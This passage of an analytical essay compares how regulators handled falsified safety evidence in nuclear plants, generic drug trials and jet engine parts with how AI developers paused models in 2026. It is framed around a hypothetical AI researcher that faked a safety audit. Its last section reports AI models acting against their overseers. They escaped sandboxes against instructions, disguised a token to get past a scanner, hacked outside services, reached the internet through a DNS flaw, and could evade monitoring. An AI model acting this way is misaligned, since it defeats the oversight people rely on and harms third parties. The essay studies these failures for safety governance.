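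Every input to this estimate is debatable. Someone who began by thinking the model four times as likely to be unsafe as safe would put the risk at nearly 4% after the loss of one support, even with no correction for fraud. The ratios also can't be multiplied if the red team and the monitor tend to miss the same things. The DeepMind reviewers weighed evidence in a similar way and found the exercise valuable, but they decided against publishing numbers because the likelihoods were so subjective and the tests overlapped. Barrett and colleagues tried to make such estimates more reproducible by using language models in place of a panel of experts. A company that had just found its AI researcher to be dishonest would need to choose those models carefully.

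The company can at least choose its starting odds, ratios and limit before launch. If it chooses them after the discovery, with customers waiting, it can get a figure below 1% from almost any surviving evidence.

### Degraded equipment in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers face an easier version of the question when a safety component turns out to be worse than its design assumed. In an operability determination, they decide whether it can still do its job. The standard in the NRC's guidance to its inspectors is a reasonable expectation, rather than certainty, that the component would work when needed. For example, if a cooling pipe has corroded below its design thickness, engineers measure the remaining wall and calculate whether it would withstand the pressures of an accident. If it would, the plant can keep running while they plan a repair. If they can't support that expectation, they must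 declare the pipe inoperable, and the completion times described earlier start.

The guidance is stricter than "reasonable expectation" may suggest. A component is either operable or inoperable at any moment, so a plant can't classify it as undetermined and keep running. Engineers also have to assume that an accident happens and show that the component would still work, so they can't defend a weak component by arguing that an accident is improbable. An AI developer that followed the same rule could not excuse an unreliable monitor by saying that the model probably won't misbehave.

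People can measure how well the monitor still works, because it has a defined job and they can plant violations to see whether it catches them. They can't do this with the audit, because it consisted of the company's knowledge about the model, and once that knowledge is in doubt, there is nothing left to measure.

### Hunterston B

At Hunterston B, a nuclear power station on the west coast of Scotland, a regulator had to judge the condition of two reactor cores. Each core contained about 3,000 graphite bricks, with channels for the fuel and the control rods. The bricks crack with age, and nobody can replace them. In March 2018 the operator, EDF Energy, shut down Reactor 3 for an inspection and found cracks forming faster than its models had predicted. It later estimated that the core had about 370 cracks, more than the 350 the existing safety case allowed. The main fear was that a severe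 earthquake might distort a badly cracked core and prevent the control rods from dropping in to stop the chain reaction.

The cracks did not prove that the reactor would fail in an earthquake, and EDF believed that the original limit was very conservative. Before restarting, EDF still inspected more of the graphite, analysed how a cracked core would move in an earthquake, and submitted a revised safety case to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator. In August 2019 ONR allowed Reactor 4, which had fewer cracks, to run for about four months. In 2020 it allowed each reactor to run for about six months. After more inspections, both ran for a last limited period in 2021, and the station closed permanently in January 2022.

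Hunterston B supports the claim that a system with a known, worsening defect can sometimes operate safely on a narrower safety case. ONR limited each permission to an amount of operation that the evidence could cover, after which it lapsed. But Reactor 3 stood idle for more than two years before its first restart, and the revised case relied largely on new inspections and analysis rather than on what remained of the old one. An AI developer citing this precedent would have to halt the model, re-examine it, and then request permission to run it for a few months.

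### Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed the operator of Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, to keep running it and inspect it later. In reactors of this type, the control rods enter through nozzles in the thick steel lid of the vessel that holds the core. In early 2001, inspections at a similar plant in South Carolina revealed cracks running around some nozzles. If a crack ran most of the way round, the nozzle could break off and cooling water would pour out through the hole. In August the NRC asked operators about their plans to look for such cracks, and it wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by 31 December.

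FirstEnergy planned to run the Davis-Besse nuclear plant until 31 March 2002 and inspect it during the refuelling shutdown. NRC staff thought, with good reason, that this was too late, and in November they drafted an order to close the plant. A critical report published by NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, points out that cracks had already been found at every other American plant of the same kind. A speech on NIRS's site quotes a FirstEnergy vice-president as telling the NRC on 8 November that there was "a high likelihood" of leaks at Davis-Besse.

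The NRC never issued the order. After a public meeting with FirstEnergy on 28 November, NRC staff wrote that they had "sufficient information" to justify operation until 16 February 2002. In the same document they conceded that the added risk of core damage could exceed their normal guidelines, but did not think it an undue risk to the public. NRC chairman Richard Meserve later defended the decision in a letter that the NRC published (2003). He wrote that the staff had always been open to new information, and that the order became unnecessary once FirstEnergy agreed to the February date and to compensatory measures.

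The plant shut down on 16 February as agreed. Inspections found cracks in five of the 69 nozzles, according to ENR, an engineering magazine. This was the problem everyone had been discussing. In early March, workers repairing one of the nozzles discovered a second problem. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten a cavity through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only the vessel's stainless steel lining, less than a centimetre thick, still held the pressure there. Jack Grobe of the NRC told Ideastream (2002), a public broadcaster in Ohio, that this was "unprecedented degradation in a critical barrier".

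NRC staff had weighed only the danger of cracked nozzles. They did not know that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's lid, and Ideastream reported that the agency would have closed the plant immediately if it had known. The compensatory measures did not address the hole either, since running the reactor slightly cooler might slow the cracking but would do nothing for the lid. In 2004 the NRC estimated that the plant's condition had added about 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage over the year before the shutdown, which is thousands of times the 1 in a million at which industry guidance calls for extra precautions.

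Some of the surviving evidence was also false. To argue for a later inspection, FirstEnergy had relied on its accounts of earlier ones, which had supposedly shown most of the nozzles to be sound. In fact, deposits of boric acid had hidden much of the vessel head from view. In 2006 the company accepted responsibility for false statements that its employees had knowingly made to the NRC, and agreed to pay $28 million. The agency had judged the remaining evidence sufficient without establishing whether the party that supplied it was reliable. (Regulators have had to deal with other falsified nuclear records, which come up in the next section.)

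There is a case for the NRC's decision, since the lining held and nobody was hurt. The cavity had been growing for years, so an inspection on 31 December would have found a hole almost as large, only seven weeks earlier. The agency's inspector general criticised how the decision was handled, but George Mulley of that office told ENR that its report did not accuse staff of sacrificing public safety. Still, the staff did not know that the lining would last until February. An inspection would also have been an easy way to replace the missing evidence, and the agreement postponed it.

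After the discovery, the NRC issued a bulletin on 18 March 2002 that required other operators to report on the condition of their own vessel heads. Davis-Besse remained shut for two years, until the agency allowed a restart in March 2004. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Damage* (2003) describes safety tests and inspections still under way in February 2003.

A company that continues on the surviving evidence could repeat both mistakes. It might check whether the red-teaming rules out the deception the audit was supposed to detect, without checking what else a dishonest AI researcher could have damaged, such as the training data. It might also rely on a team's summary of old tests when the team could run new ones within days.

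### If the original standard was low

The argument assumes that the safety case met a demanding standard before it lost part of its evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that developers are unlikely to produce such cases for the systems that would need them most. By a high-assurance safety case he means an auditable argument that the existential risk from a company is very low, perhaps below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. If AI that surpasses top human experts arrives within about four years, he thinks there is a less than 20% chance that a company will make such a case before deploying it. The company would need security that could resist the most capable attackers, and it would have to rule out scheming, which nobody yet knows how to do convincingly. He also doubts that competing companies would pause without outside pressure.

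If Greenblatt is right, comparing the remaining evidence with the standard at launch is a weak test. A company that launched on an informal judgement can informally judge that the remaining evidence is about as good. When a second source fails, it can compare what is left with the already reduced case. After several such losses, it may be running the model on very little evidence, though no single step looked large. A limit fixed in advance, such as the 1% in the invented example, prevents this because the company has to measure what remains against the same number each time.

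A developer might answer that it never claimed high assurance, so losing one audit barely affects its reasons for running the model. That may be true, but then the developer is accepting a risk for the expected benefits, and it should defend the decision on those terms. It can't also tell customers or regulators that the surviving evidence shows the model is safe. Greenblatt expects safety cases with a lower threshold to affect companies' behaviour only slightly, and least of all at the less responsible companies, which have the most to gain from a standard that the surviving evidence can meet.

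## How regulators acted when safety evidence proved false

Regulators have several times learned that someone had forged, altered or left out the evidence behind an approval, although the product seemed to work normally. These cases resemble a tainted audit more than the 737 MAX case does, because the 737 MAX had already crashed. The regulators knew about the bad evidence when they decided what to stop, and they rarely stopped everything. At Davis-Besse, the false statements came to light only afterwards. European drug regulators gave the fullest written reasons, and their rule is close to the test proposed by people who defend relying on the surviving evidence.

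### Medicines tested by GVK Biosciences

A company that wants to sell a generic medicine in the European Union can show that its version is bioequivalent to the original instead of repeating the original clinical trials. Two versions are bioequivalent if the body absorbs the drug to the same extent and at the same speed from both. Companies usually test this by giving both versions to volunteers and measuring the drug in their blood. Many companies hired GVK Biosciences, a contractor in Hyderabad, India, to run these studies.

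In May 2014 French inspectors examined nine of GVK's trials and found manipulated electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's activity) in all nine. The manipulation had gone on for at least five years. It made the inspectors doubt every other clinical record from those trials, even though an electrocardiogram does not measure how much of a drug reaches the blood.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) asked GVK whether the manipulation was limited to particular years, trials or people, and GVK could not show that it was. EMA's *Conclusions scientifiques et motifs de la suspension des autorisations* explains that the agency's scientific committee therefore treated as unreliable every bioequivalence study with clinical work at the site since it opened in 2004, including studies from years in which nobody had found any manipulation.

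The committee then recommended suspending each medicine until its manufacturer produced a new study, unless the manufacturer already had acceptable evidence of bioequivalence from somewhere else. According to EMA's *GVK Biosciences*, this removed around 700 forms and strengths of medicines from the market and kept around 300. National authorities could postpone a suspension for up to 24 months if patients critically needed the medicine and had no suitable alternative, but the manufacturer still had to submit a new study within 12 months.

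Manufacturers raised objections that an AI developer might also raise. Some pointed to audits and inspections of the same site that had found nothing serious. The committee answered that an inspection examines only a sample of the work, so a good result does not guarantee that the rest is sound and cannot cancel a later finding of fraud. Others said that years of use had produced no sign of harm or reduced effectiveness. The committee agreed, but it doubted that the reporting system could have detected either. A developer whose model has run for six months without a known incident would have to address the same doubt about its own incident reporting.

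The makers of alendronate, an osteoporosis drug, had a better argument, which was that GVK had only handled the volunteers and another laboratory had analysed the blood samples. The committee rejected this too, because honest analysis can't make unreliable data from the clinic reliable. Rescoring a tainted AI audit has the same limit. If the AI researcher ran the tests, honest scorers can correct its marks, but they also need to know that the transcripts are genuine and that none are missing.

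EMA was strict about evidence but slow to act on it. Some countries suspended medicines early as a precaution (BioSpace's *GVK Biosciences review*), but the EU-wide suspensions took effect only on 21 August 2015 (Pink Sheet's *EU confirms suspension of 700 drugs hit by Indian CRO issues*), 15 months after the inspection. Meanwhile, EMA told patients to keep taking their medicines. This delay was easier to defend than a similar delay would be for an AI model that might cause a catastrophe, because a poorly absorbed tablet harms patients one at a time and doctors can usually prescribe another brand.

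The agency has since handled other contractors the same way. EMA's *Panexcell Clinical Laboratories* announced suspensions that would last until more reliable sources supplied data, again with no evidence of harm.

Under EMA's rule, the company in the invented example would lose its permission to deploy the model as before, because its red-teaming was never enough by itself. It could ask for an exception if customers depended on the model and had no substitute. But EMA's 24-month limit on exceptions is longer than most frontier models stay at the frontier, so an AI regulator that copied the exception would need a much shorter limit.

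### The steel files at Le Creusot

The French nuclear regulator, ASN, dealt with suspect parts already inside working reactors. Creusot Forge, a plant then owned by the nuclear company Areva, made heavy steel components. After an anomaly was found in the vessel of a new reactor at Flamanville in late 2014, ASN asked Areva to review Creusot Forge's past work. In April 2016 Areva reported irregularities in the manufacturing checks on about 400 parts made since 1965, of which about 50 seemed to be in service in French reactors. According to ASN, the files contained inconsistencies, modifications and omissions, some of them in test results.

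ASN did not order a general shutdown. EDF, which runs the reactors, studied the irregularities and concluded that those in its operating reactors did not affect safety. EDF had an interest in that conclusion, though it had not written the files. ASN repeated the analysis with IRSN, its technical support organisation, starting with the 23 irregularities that could matter most. According to ASN's *Areva NP's Creusot Forge Plant*, 21 did not compromise safety, one concerned a reactor at Bugey that was already shut down, and one concerned Fessenheim 2. ASN had not finished reviewing the other 64 irregularities in operating reactors, so the fleet kept running largely on EDF's assessment of those.

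ASN later had EDF extend the review to every file for components forged at the plant, to be completed by the end of 2018. It found 601 deviations in the files for the first twelve reactors. This count included any departure from technical, contractual or internal requirements, so it can't be compared directly with the 89 irregularities from the first investigation. ASN enforced the review through the periodic shutdowns that every reactor needs for refuelling (*Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites*, 2017). From September 2017, EDF had to submit the results for each reactor at least two months before its planned restart, and ASN would authorise the restart only after analysing them.

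This arrangement gave each reactor a deadline without an extra shutdown. An AI developer could use its own natural stopping points similarly, for example by refusing to release an update or begin the next stage of training until it has rechecked the tainted files. But this method can leave files unchecked until the next scheduled stop. That wait was tolerable in France because ASN had already examined the most worrying irregularities.

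Fessenheim 2 was the exception. In 2008 the forge made the lower shell of one of its steam generators by a process that did not match the technical file. Nobody told ASN, which certified the generator in 2012. ASN said in its July 2016 notice that it "would not have issued the test certificate" if it had known, because no particular documentation justified the departure. It suspended the certificate, and the reactor could not run without it.

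ASN asked what it would have decided in 2012 with accurate information, and restored that position until Areva could make a new case. It did this without having found that the steel was weak. A company could ask the same question about a model whose audit has become tainted. This is easier to answer than whether the model is dangerous, because the people who approved the launch can usually say whether they would have approved it without the audit.

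The fault concerned how much of the steel ingot the forge had cut away before shaping the part, which matters because impurities and carbon collect unevenly in a large ingot. To re-establish the evidence, Framatome, the renamed Areva business, examined the generator and ran chemical and mechanical tests on full-size replicas of the part. An independent organisation monitored the mechanical tests, IRSN assessed the file, and ASN consulted its advisory committee of experts. ASN lifted the suspension on 12 March 2018 after concluding that the steel had the properties the designers had assumed.

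By then, Fessenheim 2 had been off for 21 months over a part that proved fit for service. ASN could not have known the result beforehand, though advocates of continued operation could call the shutdown a waste. The decision to stop was easier than it looks because EDF had taken the reactor offline for scheduled maintenance a month before the suspension, according to World Nuclear News' *Steam generator anomalies to extend Fessenheim 2 outage*.

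### Forged certificates in South Korea

South Korea's regulator, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, handled two frauds in different ways within a year. In November 2012 the government announced that eight suppliers had forged about 60 quality certificates for 7,682 components delivered since 2003 to the state-owned operator, Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power. None of the components, which included fuses and switches, was critical to safety.

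Most of the falsely certified parts were in two reactors, Yonggwang 5 and 6, which the operator immediately took offline. Three other reactors with such parts kept running while staff replaced them. The commission widened its investigation to all 23 South Korean reactors without planning further shutdowns. It eventually counted 13,794 falsely certified parts, of which the plants had used 6,494. Once staff had replaced these, Yonggwang 5 received permission to restart on 31 December, and Yonggwang 6 soon afterwards (World Nuclear News' *South Korean units restart after probe*).

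The second fraud involved control cables that carry signals to the control room during an accident. A Korean testing institute had sent some of the testing to a Canadian laboratory, which reported that part of the cable had failed. An employee of the institute altered the result. A tip-off in April 2013 started an investigation, and at the end of May the commission ordered the operator to shut down Shin Kori 2 and Shin Wolsong 1 immediately. It also kept Shin Kori 1 shut after maintenance and refused to let the newly built Shin Wolsong 2 start. None of the four reactors could run until the operator had replaced the cables.

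World Nuclear News' *New component issues idle Korean reactors* reports that the commission stopped the reactors even though the shutdowns threatened a power shortage. They reduced the likely supply from 80,000 megawatts to about 77,000, while the government expected peak summer demand of 79,000. Ministers considered rolling blackouts.

The commission expected the work to take about four months. The operator bought cables from another manufacturer, and the commission approved them after tests and planned more tests once they were installed. In early January 2014, about seven months after the order, the commission approved the restart of the three reactors that had been in service before the fraud came to light (Dalton, 2014, *Regulator Approves Restart Of South Korean Reactors*).

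The fraud had hidden a real defect. Besides the failure in Canada, World Nuclear News' *Recabling delays Shin Kori start ups* (2013) reports that cable from the same supplier at two unfinished reactors failed both flame tests and tests of how it would perform if a reactor lost its coolant. The operator was lucky that another laboratory's records still contained a genuine result. A company with a dishonest AI researcher should first look for the equivalent, such as raw outputs that the researcher replaced with better ones, because an overwritten bad result shows where the danger lies more directly than new general tests do.

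A wider search of 22,000 test documents at 20 reactors found that 277, or about 1.3%, were false, according to World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*. That low rate is a poor measure of the risk, since one of the false documents could cover a cable needed in an accident.

The clean-up did not end the problem either. In October 2025 a South Korean legislator released audit data showing 718 counterfeit bearings at four nuclear plants (The Asia Business Daily's *One in Four KHNP Nuclear Plant Bearings Found to Be Counterfeit*). Replacing the parts that had false papers had restored confidence in those reactors, but the operator had still not learned to catch new counterfeits.

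### AOG Technics

In 2023 aviation regulators had to decide what to do about the CFM56, one of the world's most common jet engines, which powers many Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. AOG Technics, a small parts distributor in London, had sold components for it. Airlines may install a part only if it has a release certificate from an approved organisation. EASA's *Aircraft Parts Distributed by AOG Technics* says that in every confirmed case, the organisation named on the certificate denied having issued it. AOG had not disclosed where the parts or the certificates came from.

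About 30,000 CFM56 engines were in service, and the manufacturer told operators to quarantine AOG's parts immediately, according to AVweb's *Counterfeit engine parts scheme uncovered*. Regulators asked airlines and repair shops to search their records for anything AOG had supplied, but did not ground the fleet. By the time FlightGlobal reported on the search, investigators had linked 126 engines, less than 0.5% of the fleet, to AOG's parts. Britain's regulator, the CAA, confirmed that some suspect parts had reached engines on British aircraft.

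Nobody could trace the parts to their origin, but purchase and maintenance records showed where they had gone. Airlines could therefore remove suspect parts from particular engines and keep the other engines in service. An AI developer could do the same only if it had recorded every test, dataset and piece of code its AI researcher worked with. It could then remove a suspect script as easily, but undoing the effect of scores already used to train the model would be harder.

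### When the operator falsified its own records

In the cases discussed so far, the company that ran the equipment could present itself as a victim of its suppliers, but the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) falsified its own inspection records. A worker for its contractor General Electric (GE) alerted the regulator, which at first could not confirm the allegations. TEPCO had reportedly repaired the equipment and destroyed the records, but the regulator stayed in contact with the worker, who told it about another case (Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*).

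The scandal became public in August 2002. The Japan Times' *Koizumi, Hiranuma blast Tepco over alleged nuclear hazard coverup* (2002) reported that TEPCO had submitted a list of 29 suspect records about cracks, or signs of cracks, in 13 reactors at three plants. In one case on a list from TEPCO, staff found a cracked cover inside a reactor in 1991, repaired it temporarily while concealing the cracks, and replaced it the following year. In another, they asked GE for data sheets with false dates for welding work.

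In its account of the causes, TEPCO said that staff believed they did not have to report problems that did not affect safety, and that they were overconfident that they understood nuclear power best. They may have been right that some of the cracks did not affect safety, but the regulator could not check this without the records. Staff also concealed problems in tests where a failure clearly mattered. In 1991 and 1992, they manipulated airtightness checks on Fukushima Daiichi 1's containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. NS Energy reported that workers injected air to produce an acceptable reading when the pressure would not stabilise, and that they had also sealed off a pipe near a leaking valve.

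TEPCO had to inspect the actual equipment because its records could not be relied on as evidence. Some reactors went offline outside their normal maintenance schedule. The company hoped to keep two reactors at Fukushima Daiichi running, but in early 2003 it agreed to shut them because the prefecture's government had called for thorough inspections. The national regulator planned to suspend Fukushima Daiichi 1 for one year, according to a press report reposted as *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension*. The suspension was mainly a punishment. An AI developer should keep punishment separate from the work of re-establishing safety evidence, because a fixed penalty may end before that work is done or continue long after.

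The inspections of 2002 and 2003 missed a problem that was potentially more serious than many of the cracks. Years later, AP reported that TEPCO had also faked test operations at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 1992, when a pump in an emergency cooling system had failed during a government inspection.

A more recent Japanese case shows why a discredited source should not control the investigation. Chubu Electric, which owns the Hamaoka plant in an earthquake-prone area, needed to estimate the strongest shaking its reactors might face. It told the Nuclear Regulation Authority that it had calculated 20 possible patterns and selected the one closest to the average. According to The Independent, the company has since admitted that employees may have deliberately chosen a pattern that made the plant look safer. The result could therefore have been misleading even if each calculation was correct.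 The authority's reviewers had considered the estimate "generally appropriate" in 2023, before a tip-off in February 2025 led to an investigation (Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended*).

Hamaoka's reactors had been idle since 2011, so the authority only had to suspend the safety screening that two of them needed to pass before restarting. In July 2026 it announced that Chubu Electric had continued the fraud during the investigation (Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026)). Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) reports that the company had also overwritten data after the investigation began, and that the authority suspected a cover-up. A developer that catches its AI researcher cheating should therefore copy the logs and revoke the system's access to them before asking it for an explanation.

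### What decided between stopping and running

| Case | False or unreliable evidence | What stopped | What kept running, and why | Revalidation and its length | Real defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TEPCO, 2002** | Inspection records and containment leak tests | Reactors, for inspection | Some reactors, until their turn for inspection or a request from the prefecture | Physical inspections, still under way in spring 2003 | Cracks and a leaking valve |
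| **South Korea, 2012** | Certificates for fuses, switches and similar parts | The two most affected reactors | Three others, while staff replaced less critical parts | Replacement, about two months | None established |
| **South Korea, 2013** | Tests of safety cables | Two running reactors; two more stayed shut | Reactors without the suspect cables | New cables and tests, about seven months | Some cable failed tests |
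| **GVK, 2014–15** | Clinical studies | About 700 forms and strengths of medicines | About 300 with other evidence; critical medicines for a limited time | New studies, due within 12 months for critical medicines | No evidence of harm |
| **Le Creusot, 2016** | Manufacturing files | Fessenheim 2 | Most reactors, after analysis by EDF and ASN | File review to the end of 2018; 21 months offline for Fessenheim 2 | A faulty process, but a serviceable part |
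| **AOG Technics, 2023** | Release certificates | Use of AOG's parts | Engines without those parts | Search of records and quarantine | Not established |
| **Hamaoka, 2026** | Earthquake estimate | Safety screening | Nothing; the reactors were already idle | Investigation still open in July 2026 | Suspected underestimate of the shaking |

The importance of the affected part only partly explains whether regulators stopped a reactor. South Korea stopped two reactors in 2012 over parts that were not critical to safety, while French reactors kept running despite doubts about the files for their vessels, steam generators and main piping, which are among a plant's most important components. Importance mattered more within each country, where the South Korean commission was stricter about cables needed in an accident than about fuses, and ASN examined the most significant irregularities first.

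The extent of the fraud mostly determined how widely regulators searched, rather than which reactors or medicines they stopped. Creusot Forge had produced irregular files for decades, but only one reactor lost a certificate over them, because of a single part. EMA distrusted ten years of GVK's studies because the manipulation was systematic, yet medicines with other evidence kept their authorisation. The main exception is South Korea's first fraud, where the two reactors that stopped were the ones with the most uncertified parts.

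The availability of substitutes clearly affected decisions on medicines, where EMA's rule expressly made allowance for patients without an alternative. Its effect on decisions about nuclear power is less clear. In late 2012 the South Korean government warned that national power reserves might fall to 300,000 kilowatts in January, against a target of 4.5 million, if the Yonggwang reactors did not return on schedule. The commission approved the first restart on 31 December, though it is unclear whether the warning influenced the decision. The following May, it stopped reactors despite a forecast shortage. Japan's utilities could fall back on other fuels. While all four of its Hamaoka reactors were out of service in that earlier period, Chubu Electric postponed closing two oil-fired units, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

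The availability of independent evidence best explains how regulators acted. ASN let a reactor run when analysis showed that the part was sound despite the problems in its file, and stopped the one reactor that had no such analysis. EMA kept the medicines that had acceptable evidence from other sources. In the South Korean cable case, the independent evidence was unfavorable, because the Canadian laboratory had reported a failure. AOG's parts fit this explanation less well, since airlines removed them without first testing them for defects. Airlines could do so because replacements with genuine papers were practical.

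Regulators also seem to have found it easier to act when the equipment was already off. Fessenheim 2, Shin Kori 1 and the Hamaoka reactors were out of service when their regulators acted, and keeping a reactor shut takes less courage than ordering one to stop. A developer that discovers tainted evidence between training runs will probably find it easier to be cautious than one that discovers it during a run.

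Seven cases are too few to separate causes that occur together. In the cable case, for example, an important part, a known failure and a serious fraud all favoured stopping. The sample also omits frauds that nobody discovered and minor ones that a regulator settled quietly. Tip-offs exposed the frauds at TEPCO and Hamaoka and the forged cable tests, so the number of cases partly reflects how many people were willing to report what they knew. When an AI system does research alone, there may be no human witness to report a fraud.

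No accidents are known to have happened during these interim periods, but that is weak evidence that continuing to operate was safe. If a bad component raised a reactor's chance of a serious accident to 1 in 1,000 a year, the reactor would still have a 99.8% chance of running for two years without one.

### Testing metal and testing models

The nuclear precedents are most reassuring when somebody could replace a part or measure it again. Framatome could test replicas of the Fessenheim shell because observation does not change the strength of steel, and steel of the same composition is as strong in a laboratory as in a reactor if the tests reproduce the right conditions.

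A developer can copy a model exactly and test thousands of copies without damaging the original, whereas Framatome had to forge replicas and show that they were representative. But a model's behaviour depends on its situation, and even an exact copy may behave differently if it recognises a test. More trials reduce the effect of chance, but they do not help if the model behaves well in every trial for the same misleading reason, such as recognising the test.

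The difficulty differs between the supports in the invented example. Engineers can replace or retest the monitor, much as the South Korean operator replaced its cables. The alignment audit is more like one of GVK's studies, because the company needs someone else to run it again from the beginning. But the model, unlike a volunteer's blood, might react to being studied, so even an honest second audit could give the wrong answer. The company would also want logs of the model's ordinary work that the AI researcher could not have altered, since the model had less reason to suspect a test during that work.

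## What AI developers stopped and restarted in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training, testing or releasing models several times in 2026. Most of these pauses followed an incident, or a finding about what a model could do or how people could misuse it. They show which activities developers stop when they lose confidence in a model, and how much evidence they want before starting again. They can't settle what a developer should do with a suspended safety case, because none followed the discovery that someone had falsified safety evidence. Most of the details come from the companies.

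### OpenAI's long-running model

One pause affected only internal use. OpenAI had given some staff access to a general-purpose model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model then behaved in ways that existing evaluations had not captured.

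In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub, whereas earlier models had given up. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together later, and it said it was doing this to get past the scanner.

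The incidents showed that passing the earlier evaluations did not mean what OpenAI had thought, although nobody had falsified them. The evaluations suited models that work for short periods, but this model could keep looking for a way around an obstacle. Because the incidents revealed what the evaluations had missed, OpenAI was still in a better position than a company with a tainted audit.

OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to build new evaluations. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and it built a monitor that follows the whole session instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the model's work and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. Leaving that decision to the user is a weak point, since the user presumably wants the task finished.

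To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it in them again. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process on the machine that the model had permission to kill. The command did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating may partly reflect luck.

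The replay provided useful but limited evidence. OpenAI notes that the model did not always repeat its original behaviour, so some of the replays may not have tested the monitor. It also gives no figures. Even if the monitor caught all of 20 serious attempts, it could still plausibly miss up to 14% of such attempts. OpenAI also drew the test from the failures that had guided its design of the safeguards, so the result is weaker evidence about failures nobody had seen yet.

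OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, on 20 July, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since the restart. It has not said how long the pause lasted, and it set no formal standard for ending it, which is the complaint in the Alignment Forum post mentioned earlier.

### After the Hugging Face intrusion

On the day OpenAI published that account, it also found that its agents had probably carried out the 11 to 13 July attack on Hugging Face, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name (Fortune, 2026).

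The safeguards that had reassured OpenAI about its long-running model were of little help against this attack, which came from an evaluation. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL training and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from producing output for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then examined each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed further changes. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted a research prototype involved in the attack, and removed researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026).

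OpenAI kept each workload stopped until staff had cleared it, whereas airlines kept each CFM56 engine in service unless their records linked it to a suspect part. OpenAI's approach suits a developer that doesn't know how far a problem extends, provided that someone other than the workload's owner clears it.

The new controls included stronger isolation for any workload that runs code written by a model. OpenAI also arranged its networks so that compromising a single workload or service would not give access to the internet. The expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

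OpenAI extended the August restrictions on Astra, described earlier, to all its other cyber-related work. By 18 August, a significant number of workloads still had to be moved to environments that met the restrictions. Safety and alignment research was to move first.

### The pause in reinforcement learning

For two weeks, OpenAI also paused RL training on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued, according to Fortune.

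OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer. Before restarting it, OpenAI wanted both better security and more evidence that the model would behave as intended, which it planned to gather from smaller training runs and evaluations. The August announcement of the hold did not specify how much evidence would be enough. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company lifted the hold on 28 August, ten days after announcing it.

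Small runs are a sensible way to learn about a large one without taking the full risk, but some behaviour may appear only in the large run. OpenAI had just seen this with its long-running model, whose persistence exposed faults that tests of less persistent models had missed. A company that has lost an audit could still use small runs, as long as the discredited AI researcher didn't design or score them.

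The August announcement concerned research and training. It contained no new safety argument for the models customers were already using, so their deployment in effect continued on the existing evidence. This was reasonable if the incident revealed only a weak research environment, but less so if it also revealed a disposition that the released models shared. OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack, which helps address that concern for future releases but is less informative about models already on sale.

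### METR and Redwood's review

Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's monitoring while these pauses were under way. Each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to avoid monitoring.

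OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their summary on 22 October. They had reviewed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it, so their findings don't show that the expanded system has the same faults.

The findings weaken some older evidence, because if an agent could avoid the monitor, a clean monitoring record from before 21 July is a less convincing sign that nothing happened. This is the closest the 2026 record comes to tainted evidence, although nobody had lied. A developer would have to work out which safety arguments relied on those records, much as the company in the invented example would have to trace what relied on the audit.

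The public has only a broad summary of the review. OpenAI received a 61-page report and had the right to redact sensitive information from the published version. The reviewers could not independently disclose what it removed, and they expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

### The September halt

OpenAI's next pause came after a safeguard it had introduced over the summer failed. The company had cut frontier models off from the live internet during training and given them an "offline world" of saved web pages to practise browsing on. In September, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and reached a public chatbot.

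The incident happened on 20 September. OpenAI's own statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives that date, as does the September report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, probably because it dropped the zero.

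Of the year's episodes, this one most closely resembles a suspended safety case. According to IANS, OpenAI reported that an assumption in the run's safety case had failed. The company first stopped the affected run and later widened the pause to training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It did not resume training the model that had escaped. The escape showed that the containment could fail, which weakened the safety case for other runs that used the same containment, even if their models had not misbehaved.

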